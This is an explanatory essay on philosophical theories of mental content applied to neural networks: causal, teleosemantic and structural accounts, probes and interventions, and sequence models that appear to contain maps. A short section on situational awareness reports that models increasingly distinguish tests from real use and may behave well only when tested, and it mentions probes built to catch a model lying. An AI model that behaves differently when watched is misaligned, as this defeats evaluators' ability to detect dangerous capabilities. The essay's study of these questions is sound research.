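# What makes an AI system's internal model a model of the actual world

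## What it means for an internal state to be about the world

An artificial neural network turns inputs, such as camera images or text, into outputs, such as motor commands or more text. In between, it passes through internal states, which are long lists of numbers that depend on the input. Researchers routinely describe some of these states as being about something, for example by saying that a certain pattern stands for a cat or for Paris. Philosophers call the question of what could make such a description true "Brentano's problem", after Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who raised it about minds. The question now has practical importance because people who study the safety of AI systems want to know whether a system's internal model is a model of the actual world, including the circumstances in which the system itself is running, or only of a game, a simulator or a body of text.

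Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera films a living room. A neural network processes the images, and somewhere inside it is a simplified floor plan marked with the robot's position. That plan contains all the information needed to control the motors.

The claim that this machine models a world is fairly weak. It requires only internal states that match the possible states of some domain, which could be a room in a video game or a room in a house. The claim that the machine models the *actual* world is stronger. It means that the machine's floor plan is about this living room, so the plan becomes wrong if the owner moves the sofa overnight. Moving the sofa would not make a plan of a video-game room wrong. A still stronger claim is that the machine knows its own place in the actual world. A printed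 atlas can be right in every detail without marking where its reader is. Even a marked position would establish little about the machine's place in the world, since a machine could track its distance from the wall to the centimetre and have no state that differs between the customer's home and the test room at the factory.

### Being about something, and being wrong about it

A *representation* is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its *content* is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who, out of the corner of an eye, sees crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. The content of the person's internal state is *cat*, but its *target*, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper. This mismatch between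 content and target is called *misrepresentation*.

The vacuum's plan has a content too (sofa under the window) and should have a target (this room, tonight). We need one explanation of what makes a certain pattern mean *sofa under the window*, and another of what aims it at this room rather than another room or none. A system could have the content without the target, and it would then model a world but not the actual one.

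A system doesn't need a mind to have internal states that are about the world. Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

In machine learning, the word "representation" usually has a looser sense than in philosophy. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) say that engineers use it for any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. This usage is fine unless someone confuses it with the philosophical one. Their example is the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who compared which inputs different models encode as similar. They found that these patterns of similarity grow more alike as models get bigger and better, even between image models and text models, and proposed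 that the models are all converging on one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that two systems can organise their inputs in the same way even if nothing determines what either system's states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models offer more chances for accidental matches and found that many of the reported effects disappeared once they corrected for this. Some local agreement survived. Even if all of it had, it would have been evidence of shared structure, and a further argument would have been needed to show that the models' states are about reality.

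### Reading a network and changing it

That inner structure is usually described as a *world model*, which captures the states of some domain and how they change. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. It adds that such a model need not reproduce the external world in full, only what prediction and control require. Li and colleagues require only a model of the current state, but they specify much more exactly where to look for it.

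Their definition goes like this. Let *w* be the state of the living room and α(*w*) the camera image of it. The first part of the network's computation, *f*₁, turns the image into internal activity. Let *g* be some way of reading a floor plan off that activity, and let φ be a way of drawing the floor plan straight from the room, without any network. The network contains a world model if, to a good approximation,

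*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Reading the plan from the network, which receives the camera's image of the room, gives the same plan as measuring the room with a tape measure. Both *g* and φ must be simple. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because one could choose any *g*, however contorted, and call its output the model.

If an equally simple decoder could recover the floor plan directly from the camera image, finding the plan in the network's internal state doesn't show that the network worked it out. Inputs contain this kind of structure more often than one might expect. For example, tables of which words occur near which other words already contain a rough map of relations such as country to capital, before any network processes them. Finding a floor plan inside the network is also unsurprising if the network's task was to output one.

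Li and colleagues allow *w* to be any object on which one can define a function, and in one of their examples the "world" is a set of pairs of numbers in an arithmetic exercise. The equation can hold just as well for a simulated room as for the living room. So passing this test shows that a network models a world but leaves open whether it models the actual one.

In practice, the reading *g* is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal activity. However, a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Similarly, the longtime owner of an old refrigerator can tell from its hum whether the door is ajar, but the refrigerator makes no use of the hum. Researchers therefore also use an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the internal activity, to see what that activity does. If someone pushes the thermostat's needle down to 50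 by hand and the boiler comes on, the needle's position affects the boiler.

Radford and colleagues used both tools in 2017, in an experiment that Li and colleagues take as their worked example. The network's only task was to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, but one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. So the network carried the information and used it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) treat carrying information and using it as separate achievements. They place a third between the two, which is having the information in a form that the rest of the system could easily use, whether or not it does.

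Li and colleagues interpret the neuron as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. They may be right, but the neuron might equally be about the tone of the text, which can differ from the reviewer's mood because people sometimes write cheerful reviews when they are in a bad mood or are paid to. A probe and the intervention would both succeed under either interpretation, so choosing between the interpretations requires a theory of content.

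### Three theories of content

Smoke carries information about fire. *Causal theories* build on connections of this kind. They hold that a state is about whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reviews the different versions. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of fire is 1. Others require only that the state raise the probability. The causal connection can also be indirect. A barometer's reading carries information about a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause it, because a fall in air pressure causes both. On a causal theory, the vacuum's state is about the sofa because sofas reliably cause it. But patterns of light and patterns of pixels in the camera also reliably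 cause it, and occasionally a large dog does too. This leaves open which of its causes the state is about.

*Teleosemantic theories* explain representation in terms of purpose. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but evolution kept hearts because they pumped, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that has stopped still has that function but is failing to perform it. In the same way, these theories hold, a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to track, and misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these standards of proper function are meant to be descriptive facts about history, with no "ought" in them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a neural network counts as selection of the kind these theories need, because training keeps the settings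 that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since both processes give a clear sense of success and failure.

If so, what training selects for matters a great deal. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is typically trained in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model receives pieces of existing text and learns to predict what comes next. Given the opening of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", it learns to put a high probability on "way". *Fine-tuning* is further training on rated answers or completed tasks. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this training history to determine what counts as success for such a model. It remains open whether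 predicting the next word selects for states that track the world or states that track text about the world.

A person can plan a route on a street map because the marks on it stand in the same relations to one another as the streets do. *Structural theories* hold that a set of states is about whatever shares its pattern of relations, provided that the system uses the match. They add this condition because two things can resemble each other by accident. Philosophers call a match between inner and outer structure an *exploited correspondence* when the system's processing relies on it and it explains the system's success. The vacuum's plan would qualify if distances on it match distances in the room and the network steers by them. But a pattern can fit more than one thing. A map of one town with a regular grid of streets may fit another such town equally well, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept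 that structure alone would not settle which of several matching domains a state refers to.

Chalmers sorts the main proposals for what makes an internal state about something into principles about information (what causes the state) and principles about use (what the state goes on to do), and reports that theorists increasingly appeal to both. Goldstein and Levinstein examine the conditions that the various theories impose and conclude that there is a strong case that language models meet all of them. They argue well that such models have representations of some kind, but give weaker support for any claim about which domain those representations are about. That second claim is the harder one to establish, and it is needed to show that a model represents the actual world.

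### How the question reached alignment research

Comparing beliefs to maps doesn't fully explain how beliefs can be about the world, though many people in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) long pictured beliefs as a map and the world as the territory. A map means something to a person who reads it, so if a belief is a map, there must be a reader inside the head. That reader's understanding of the map would be another belief, and so another map. Appealing to the match between map and territory doesn't obviously help, because a match runs both ways. Paris carries exactly as much information about a map of Paris as the map carries about Paris, yet nobody thinks the city is about the map.

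The relation between a map and a city is asymmetric because a cartographer changes the map to fit the city and leaves the city alone. This asymmetry led some alignment researchers to a version of teleosemantics in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. No inner reader is needed to interpret the symbol, since evolution and training can do the optimising without understanding anything.

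Others reached the same conclusion through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers ask what a list of activations represents, much as philosophers ask what a lump of matter represents, and both groups began with correlation. To find a network's state for *horse*, a researcher looks for activity that appears only when there is a horse, and whenever there is one. But networks make mistakes. If the true horse state also fires at the occasional cow in the dark, the search will reject it or label it as a mixture of several concepts. Some researchers therefore proposed asking what training had shaped the state to do, as well as what it now correlates with. Not all of them were sure that teleosemantics is the right theory, but they argued that because it can account for error at all, the problem is not hopeless.

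### Situational awareness

Safety researchers worry more about systems that might model themselves than about a robot vacuum that models a floor plan. *Situational awareness* is a system's knowledge of what it is, how people trained it and what its deployment situation is. Its *deployment situation* is the real circumstances in which it is running, including when, where, for whom and with what effects.

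The term "situational awareness" came into AI safety from Ajeya Cotra. LessWrong's *Situational Awareness* quotes Cotra's description of "a cluster of skills", including making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world and understanding one's position relative to actors who may have power over one. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* treats it as a matter of degree and places agents that play in toy worlds near the bottom. Michel and Rudkiewicz, in *Situational Awareness*, summarise a stricter definition that Berglund and colleagues gave in 2023. The model must know in technical detail how people develop models like it, be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and know that all this is information about itself. The last condition requires *self-location*, which means knowing which place, time or situation in the world is one's own. Tests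 tend to cover only part of this definition. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, includes a task on whether a model can identify that it is in deployment, fine-tuning or evaluation.

Developers test their systems before release, and a system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models now make this distinction more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that this makes test results less trustworthy.

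Whether a model really represents its own situation affects how we should expect it to behave in new cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test in which a prompt tells the reader to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. Models answer in German. One explanation is that the model has a state that is about itself and uses it to choose the language. Another is that training has taught it what to reply when the words "if you're an AI" appear. Both explanations fit the result, but a habit tied to particular words should fade when the wording changes, while a state about the model's own situation could affect any plan it makes, including plans that no tester thought to ask about.

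Lie detection faces the same issue. Researchers have trained probes to detect from a language model's activity whether a statement is true, hoping to catch the model when its output contradicts its "belief". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recounts the reply of the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that information in the activity is not a belief until the system uses it as one. It also describes how later experimenters added interventions to check whether the system does so. Knowing which concepts are active wouldn't be enough either, because, as Chalmers notes, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans".

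### Cases in which the theories come apart

If a robot vacuum still cleans the flat it was trained in, all three theories imply that its internal states are about that flat. The flat causes those states, training shaped them to track the flat, and the vacuum's floor plan shares the flat's structure. This case therefore can't help anyone choose between the theories. The useful cases are those in which the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training, or in which a text, sensor or simulator comes between the system and what it supposedly represents.

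Eight cases contain such gaps. The first is a simple detector that fires at the wrong thing. The second is the board positions and city maps that researchers have looked for inside networks trained on sequences, and the third is a language model before and after fine-tuning. In the fourth, a camera feed shows a diamond, so a sensor sits between the system and the object. In the fifth, a robot that learned in a simulator now works in a real room with the same network. The sixth and seventh, a chatbot that would not accept the date and a model that distinguishes tests from real use, concern the system's own situation. The eighth compares the risk from a chess program with the risk from a general planning agent.

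The same three questions apply to each. What causes the state, and which link in that causal chain is the candidate for its content? What did evolution, design or training select the state to track? What structure do the system's states share with some domain, actual or not, and does the system's processing rely on that match? A probe can help identify shared structure, but testing whether the processing relies on it requires an intervention. Finding out what training selected the state to track requires examining the training history, which measurements of the finished network can't replace.

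## A detector that fires at the wrong thing

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of it. Usually this is an insect, but a healthy frog snaps just as readily at a speck of dirt. A brain state triggers the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state is about. If its content is *fly*, the frog misrepresents the dirt, but if its content is *small, dark, moving thing*, the frog represents the dirt correctly, even though dirt isn't food.

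An image network can raise the same puzzle. Suppose engineers train a network to label photographs of animals, and one of its units, or artificial neurons, becomes active (*fires*) at photographs of horses. The unit also fires at a photograph of a cow in a dark field. Most people would call this a mistake, but the unit may instead be a detector of horses-or-cows-at-night that is working correctly. The example is adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who imagined a person mistaking a cow for a horse on a dark night.

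The fact that the engineers wanted a horse detector doesn't settle the matter. A false sentence in an encyclopedia is false because of what readers take it to mean, but a theory of content should explain error without relying on a reader. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes this a condition on full-blown representation. A mismatch has to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment.

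### What causes can settle

On the crudest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Horses make the unit fire, so it is about horses. But the cow at night also made it fire, so it is about cows at night too, and that firing was correct. The same goes for a blurred donkey or a horse-shaped bush. If the unit is about anything that makes it fire, no firing can be wrong. Fodor calls this the *disjunction problem*, because the unit's content becomes a disjunction such as "horse or cow at night".

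Something can cause a thought that isn't about it even when nobody has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears a question about what kind of animal Fido is and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought is about a dog, not a question.

Fred Dretske started from his strict condition on carrying information, by which a state *R* *indicates* a condition *C* when P(*C* | *R*) = 1. The connection can be local and needn't be a law of nature. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that a person is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them, a ringing bell no longer indicates that a person is there.

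Indication can't be wrong, because if a detector's firing indicates a dog, there is a dog. To explain how a representation can be wrong, Dretske proposed a learning period. A teacher trains the learner in good conditions until an internal state responds to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. Once the training ends, the state means *dog*, and a fox that sets it off produces an error.

Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. This is less of a difficulty with networks, because engineers usually stop changing the weights (the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next) on a particular day. But he also pointed out that a fox would have set off the state if one had wandered past just before the lessons ended. By the same reasoning, a night cow shown on the last day of training would have set off our unit, so we could equally conclude that it had learned *horse or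 night cow*. The teachers here are the annotators who labelled the photographs, and they meant horses. But if their intention settles what the unit learned, then their thoughts supply its content, and the theory was supposed to explain where content comes from in the first place.

Counting only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as daylight, doesn't help much. Fodor asked why a state shouldn't mean one thing in good light and something broader in bad light.

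His own theory, which he published in 1987 and later refined, is called *asymmetric dependence*. A state means *horse* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, its power to do so depends on the horses' power to do so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

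The idea is that cows at night set off the unit only because they look like horses. If we broke the connection between horses and the unit, cows would no longer set it off either, but if we broke the connection between cows and the unit, perhaps by making it sensitive to udders, horses still would. The third condition is there because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate earlier, even though salivation doesn't mean *food*.

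The main objection is that nothing seems to make the dependence hold unless the state already has a meaning. A fox makes me think of a dog because I mistake it for a dog, but that explanation assumes that my thought is about dogs. Without the meaning, the state is just a physical event, and many things should be able to cause it independently. In a network, the unit fires if the sum of its weighted inputs is high enough, and the pixels of a cow at night can make it high enough by themselves. Horses affect the result only through the training that set the weights, and Fodor's third condition excludes history.

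Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa add that a drug or a well-placed electrode could set off almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could set it off too. Interpretability researchers do something similar whenever they set a unit's activity by hand. If setting the activity by hand counts as causing the unit to fire, that cause doesn't depend on horses, and hardly any unit in any network would meet the second condition.

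### What the detector is for

In teleosemantic theories, what a detector represents depends partly on its history. But the frog's history doesn't obviously give its detector a single content. Fodor argued that if nearly everything small, dark and moving around the ancestral pond was a fly, evolution could not have favoured fly detectors over detectors of small dark things, since the same frogs would have survived either way.

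The usual reply is that a trait is selected *for* the effects that caused its selection, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories explains why this doesn't settle what the frog's detector represents. Detecting small dark things and getting food both helped the frog, because it got food *by* detecting small dark things. Proponents of teleosemantics therefore have to pick which link in this causal chain determines what the detector represents, and the main versions of the theory differ on this.

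Ruth Millikan looks at the *consumer* of a state, meaning whatever uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the visual state to aim the tongue. For past snaps to help frogs survive, there had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means something like *frog food there*. The match between state and food need not have been reliable, only frequent enough for the benefits to outweigh the wasted snaps, which is an advantage over Dretske's demand for certainty. Critics complain that the method puts too much into the content. For a snap to help, the fly also had to be free of disease and there had to be no hungry crow nearby, but few people want to say that the state represents the absence of a crow.

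Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, also starts from what the state leads to. If a state *R* prompts behaviour *B* in a system whose purpose is *E*, then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* will bring about *E*. If *E* were survival and reproduction, the frog's state would mean *reproduction enhancer*, so Papineau asks for the purpose specific to the prey-catching system. If a frog catches a fly but can't digest it, the stomach has failed, but the prey-catching system has done its job. That job is to catch flying insects, so the state means *flying insect*. Papineau had earlier thought that the frog's state had no determinate content, but he changed his mind when he saw how to use the idea of a specific function.

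Karen Neander instead starts with what the state responds to. Evolution can select a visual system only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. On her view, the state therefore means *small, dark, moving thing*, and a healthy frog that snaps at dirt has made no visual error. Misrepresentation is still possible, for example when a brain-damaged frog tries to catch the experimenter's hand.

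Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to test these theories. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a state that red things trigger, and a liking for those things. Its descendants climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will eagerly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory the state means *red*, which is the more natural answer.

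Papineau replies that the story leaves out what else the state does. If it only sends kimu away from snorf, *snorf-free* is a reasonable reading. But if it also helps them find apples and avoid blood, redness is what all these behaviours need to succeed. Similarly, a network unit that feeds a single output gives us less evidence about what it represents than one that many different computations use.

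Evolution never shaped an image network, so these theories need some other source of functions. Papineau allows learning to be one. Nicholas Shea gives a broader account, on which a system has a task if it produces some outcome robustly (in response to different inputs and in different circumstances) and some process has *stabilised* that outcome. An outcome is stabilised when having produced it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now.

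Shea recognises three stabilising processes that can give a system a task. The first is natural selection. The second is learning from feedback, as when a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The third is contribution to an organism's own survival, as when a bacterium turns away from a harmful chemical and so survives to do it again. These processes do not always favour the same behaviour. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a task that does nothing for its survival. Deliberate design can also give a system a task, but then the purpose comes from the designer's mind. Internal states get their content by carrying information that explains how the system achieves its task, or by sharing a structure with something outside the system, as a map does.

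An image network isn't an organism and has no ancestors in the biological sense. For the horse unit, then, everything rests on learning.

### Whether training selects

At each step of training, the network receives photographs and assigns a probability to each possible label. A loss function *L* measures how far it was from the annotators' labels. With a standard loss, giving the correct label a probability of 0.6 costs −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while giving it 0.9 costs about 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

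*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step. Then the next photographs come in.

Suppose early in training the unit responds faintly to horses and pushes the output slightly towards "horse". On photographs of horses, this push lowers the loss, so the updates strengthen the connections behind it. On photographs labelled "cow", the same push raises the loss, so the updates weaken whatever made the unit respond. By the end of training, the unit responds to horses *because* responding to horses lowered the loss. We explain why hearts pump in the same way, and this parallel is the best reason to think that training can give a unit a function.

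It is less clear whether this amounts to selection. *Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury, 2008) is about people and pigeons, but its test applies to networks as well. On this account, selection needs variation, copying, and an environment in which some variants leave more copies than others. Waves grind soft rocks on a beach into sand sooner than hard ones, but this is only sorting. Rocks don't have offspring, so their hardness isn't *for* anything. A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food seems to pass the test, but someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France doesn't, because there were no competing beliefs.

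Gradient descent passes only part of this test. The network at one step produces the network at the next and passes on most of its features. If those features had been different, the next network would have inherited different ones. Kingsbury treats these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for copying. But there is normally only one network. The gradient compares it with slightly different networks that nobody builds, so no variant reproduces more than another.

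One response is to loosen the definition of selection, as Justin Garson does when he argues that differential retention can count even if nothing replicates. But hard rocks are also retained longer than soft ones, so this definition risks including them. Shea's approach seems better, since he counts learning from feedback as a separate source of functions, whether or not it resembles evolution. It also gives a way to exclude the rocks, because the updates made the unit respond to horses, while the waves didn't make any rock hard.

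A more serious doubt is whether training gives functions to single units at all. The loss measures the performance of the whole network. A network could label every animal correctly with units that each respond to a horse, a night cow, a submarine or the back leg of a tarantula, as long as it had enough of them and later layers sorted out the confusion. Backpropagation does calculate a separate adjustment for every weight, so training acts on fine details far more directly than evolution acts on single neurons, but each adjustment depends on the rest of the network. If another unit detects darkness and cancels the push towards "horse", the horse unit can fire at night cows without raising the loss, so the loss would not train it to stop. In that network, the unit would be a horse-or-night-cow detector. The same photographs could activate a horse detector that misfires at night cows. To tell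 the two apart, one needs to know what the later layers did with the unit's activity during training.

The loss compares the network's output with a label, not with an animal. If the annotators called mules horses, firing at mules reduced the error. Training therefore arguably selected the unit for tracking *what annotators call a horse*. The difference is small here, because people are good at recognising horses. It could be much larger for a language model, which learns in pre-training to predict text.

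### Ninety-nine horses to one cow

Some numbers help to separate the theories. Suppose that the trained unit fires at 95% of horses and 40% of night cows. The training set contains 10,000 photographs, of which 9,900 show horses and 100 show night cows. The unit fires at 9,405 of the horses and 40 of the cows, so the probability that a firing means a horse is

(0.95 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01) ≈ 99.6%.

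Now a farmer connects the network to a camera that photographs as many night cows as horses. The weights are the same, but in 10,000 photographs the unit fires at 4,750 horses and 2,000 cows. The probability that a photograph shows a horse when the unit fires has fallen to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

On Dretske's strict condition, the unit didn't indicate horses even during training, because the condition requires 100% and the unit reached only 99.6%. If only these two animals set it off, it indicates *horse or night cow* both before and after the move, which is the disjunction problem again.

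A firing raises the probability of a horse both in training and on the farm, but that isn't enough, because it can also raise the probability of a cow. Suppose that nine out of ten photographs show an empty field, at which the unit never fires, and that the animals in the rest are mixed as before. In training, the chance of a night cow was then 0.1%, and a firing raised it to about 0.4%. On the farm, the chance is 5%, and a firing raises it to about 30%.

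If the unit means whichever animal is the more probable cause of its firing, it means *horse* in both places, but its meaning then depends on how many cows the farmer owns. On a farm with three night cows to every horse, the cow would be the more probable cause, so buying cattle could change what the unit means. Fodor's theory avoids this problem because a dependence between laws is unaffected by the number of cows. If the dependence exists, the unit means *horse* in every case.

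The move to the farm also makes no difference on Millikan's and Papineau's theories, because it doesn't change what happened in training. Leaving aside the complication about labels, the unit means *horse* in both places, and its mistakes have risen from 40 to 2,000 per 10,000 photographs. It would still mean *horse* even if it were mistaken most of the times it fired. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle.

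On Neander's theory, the unit more plausibly means *thing with a certain horse-like look*. If a cow's outline in the dark has that look, the unit fires correctly, and the network makes its mistake later, when it turns the look into the label "horse". On Shea's theory, the unit means *horse* if getting the label right was the task that feedback stabilised. But if the farmer's corrections keep changing the weights, this recent feedback counts too, and the unit's meaning could gradually change.

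The discussion of Millikan, Papineau and Shea so far assumes that the hundred night cows in the training set were labelled "cow". Training then discouraged the detector from firing at them, but not completely, because they were only one photograph in a hundred. If the annotators had mislabelled them "horse", training would have rewarded these firings, and they would not be mistakes. If the training set had contained no night cows, training would have neither rewarded nor discouraged firing at them. A defender of Millikan could still say that firing had only ever been rewarded when there was a horse. A critic could answer that training never tested whether firing at night cows would be rewarded too. The finished weights might be nearly the same in all three cases.

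### The same weights without the training

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard case against giving the past this much weight. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate talks and behaves just as the man would. But neither evolution nor learning shaped him, so on a teleosemantic theory he has no beliefs.

Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match our network's trained weights exactly. The accidental network fires at the same horses and cows as the trained one, but on a strictly historical theory its unit has no function, means nothing and makes no mistakes. An ordinary copy of the file would be different, because its weights come from the original's training.

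Dretske tried to make this kind of verdict easier to accept with a story about his old car. A storm in a junkyard assembles an exact duplicate of it, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so there is nothing that it fails to do, even though we are tempted to call it broken. The story is fairly persuasive about gauges but less so about Swampman, perhaps because it is hard to believe that he experiences nothing.

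Papineau instead argues that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation turns out to be in the actual world, just as chemistry is a theory of what water turns out to be. An imaginary Swampman is no more relevant to it than imaginary molecules are to chemistry. He accepts that if a Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false. But complex representational systems don't arise by accident, and in practice nobody can figure out how one works without asking what its parts are for.

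On Shea's theory, Swampman starts with no content and acquires it as he acts and learns from the results. Landau and Keren think this helps with AI, because it allows a system without an evolutionary past to come to represent things. But the accidental network could acquire content this way only if somebody trained it. As long as its weights stay fixed, no feedback can change it, and it could label photographs for years without representing a horse.

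The philosopher Rosa Cao proposes that a system's functions depend on the forces that push it towards being a certain way, such as evolution and learning, rather than on its history of selection. The accidental network would come under such a force as soon as someone began to train it. But engineers fix the weights of many networks before people use them, and then no learning process is acting on the properly trained network either. Taken strictly, the proposal seems to threaten the content of the trained network's states as well.

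The accidental network shows a limit to how useful any historical theory can be for safety. It could do any harm that its trained twin could do, so concluding that a system represents nothing would not be a reason to trust it.

### Error without a past

Some alignment researchers have therefore tried to explain error without appealing to a system's history. They were responding to the researchers who had brought the horse-and-cow example into interpretability and suggested using training history to answer it.

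One proposal is to look at future selection instead of past selection. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, past selection can't show that a brain region that responds to horses is malfunctioning when it responds to a night cow. Suppose I tell a friend that I saw a horse, and the friend says it was a cow, because it had horns. If the region then stops responding to night cows, its earlier response was a mistake on this proposal, because later selection eliminated it.

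The content of a state would then depend on things that haven't happened yet. Two farms could run identical networks on identical photographs. If one developer retrained its network next month and the other went bankrupt, only the first developer's network would have misrepresented the cow. Shea objects to forward-looking functions in general because almost any effect could be beneficial in some possible future, so there would be far too many functions. Shea also argues that a future benefit can't explain why the system behaves as it does now.

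Another reply was that a mistaken prediction is all we need to call a firing an error. If a firing leads an observer to expect a horse when someone switches on a torch, and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong, whatever evolution or training had selected for. If the observer had instead thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, the state might have meant *horse or cow at night*. If later layers take a firing to mean a 99.6% chance of a horse, but on the farm they are right only 70% of the time, the network is overconfident, and we can measure by how much without knowing how it was trained.

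This is an attractive account of when a system has gone wrong, and engineers could use it, but it explains less about what makes an internal state represent horses. A network that only labels photographs doesn't predict what a torch would reveal. In a system that does make such predictions, the expectation of brown fur is itself a representation, and we can ask whether it represents brown fur or brown-fur-or-a-brown-blanket. The way to stop this regress is to say that predictions are ultimately about the system's own future inputs. Someone in the same discussion tentatively accepted this even for their own beliefs, suggesting that none of them is directly about the outside world, only about how past and present observations bear on later ones. On that view, even if the farm network learned to predict, it would at most have a model of its stream of photographs, and the cow in the field would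 matter only as the source of the next photograph.

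## Board positions and city maps inside sequence models

A network that only predicts its next input may still track whatever produces its inputs, if doing so helps it predict. Researchers have looked for this in *sequence models*, networks that learn to predict the next item in a list, such as the next word of a sentence, the next move of a game or the next turn of a taxi ride. In some, they have found what look like game boards and maps of the world, although the models never received a picture of either. The usual argument that these internal states are about boards and cities relies on resemblance, and structural theories are attempts to specify when resemblance is enough.

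### When one pattern matches another

The resemblance in question is abstract. A *structural correspondence*, or relation-preserving map, pairs inner states with outer things so that the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Let *f* assign an outer thing to each inner state, let *R* be a relation among the states, and let *S* be a relation among the things. Then *f* preserves the relation if, for all states *x* and *y*,

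*R*(*x*, *y*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds.

*R* and *S* can be quite different relations. Closeness between two patterns of activity might mirror closeness in kilometres, or similarity between two colours.

Suppose one layer of a network has only two units, so that each pattern of activity is a point on a plane. The word "Paris" produces the point (0, 0), "London" produces (1, 0) and "Warsaw" produces (0, 4).

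| Pair | Distance between activation points | Distance on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Paris–London | 1 | 344 km |
| Paris–Warsaw | 4 | 1,367 km |
| London–Warsaw | 4.12 | 1,449 km |

The order from shortest to longest is the same in both columns, and the proportions nearly agree. At 344 km per unit, the inner distances are 344, 1,376 and 1,418 km. The layer appears to contain a map of Europe.

If only the order of the distances counts, though, the match was guaranteed. Any three points with three different distances between them can be matched to any three cities whose distances differ, by pairing the point opposite the longest side with the city opposite the longest side, and so on. Any three objects in a field would usually match too. Adding more cities and requiring the distances to be proportional makes accidental matches much rarer, but only if we decide beforehand which relation inside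 the model has to match the distances between cities.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed why a structural match is uninformative if any relation counts. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had suggested that what we know about the physical world is its structure. Suppose we pair a hundred pebbles arbitrarily with a hundred cities, and say that two pebbles are related whenever their cities are less than 500 km apart. This relation is contrived, but it does hold among the pebbles, and it matches the geography perfectly. So claiming that *some* relation among the pebbles has the structure of the map is claiming only that there are enough pebbles. Likewise, claiming that some relation among a network's patterns of activity has that structure is claiming only that there are enough patterns.

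This is why most structural theorists also require the system to exploit the match. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams draws on Shea's work to divide this requirement into two conditions.

One of Williams's conditions, *causal sensitivity*, requires the system's processing to respond to the inner relation that matches the world. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to these differences. Newman's relation among the pebbles also fails this condition, because nothing the pebbles do depends on it.

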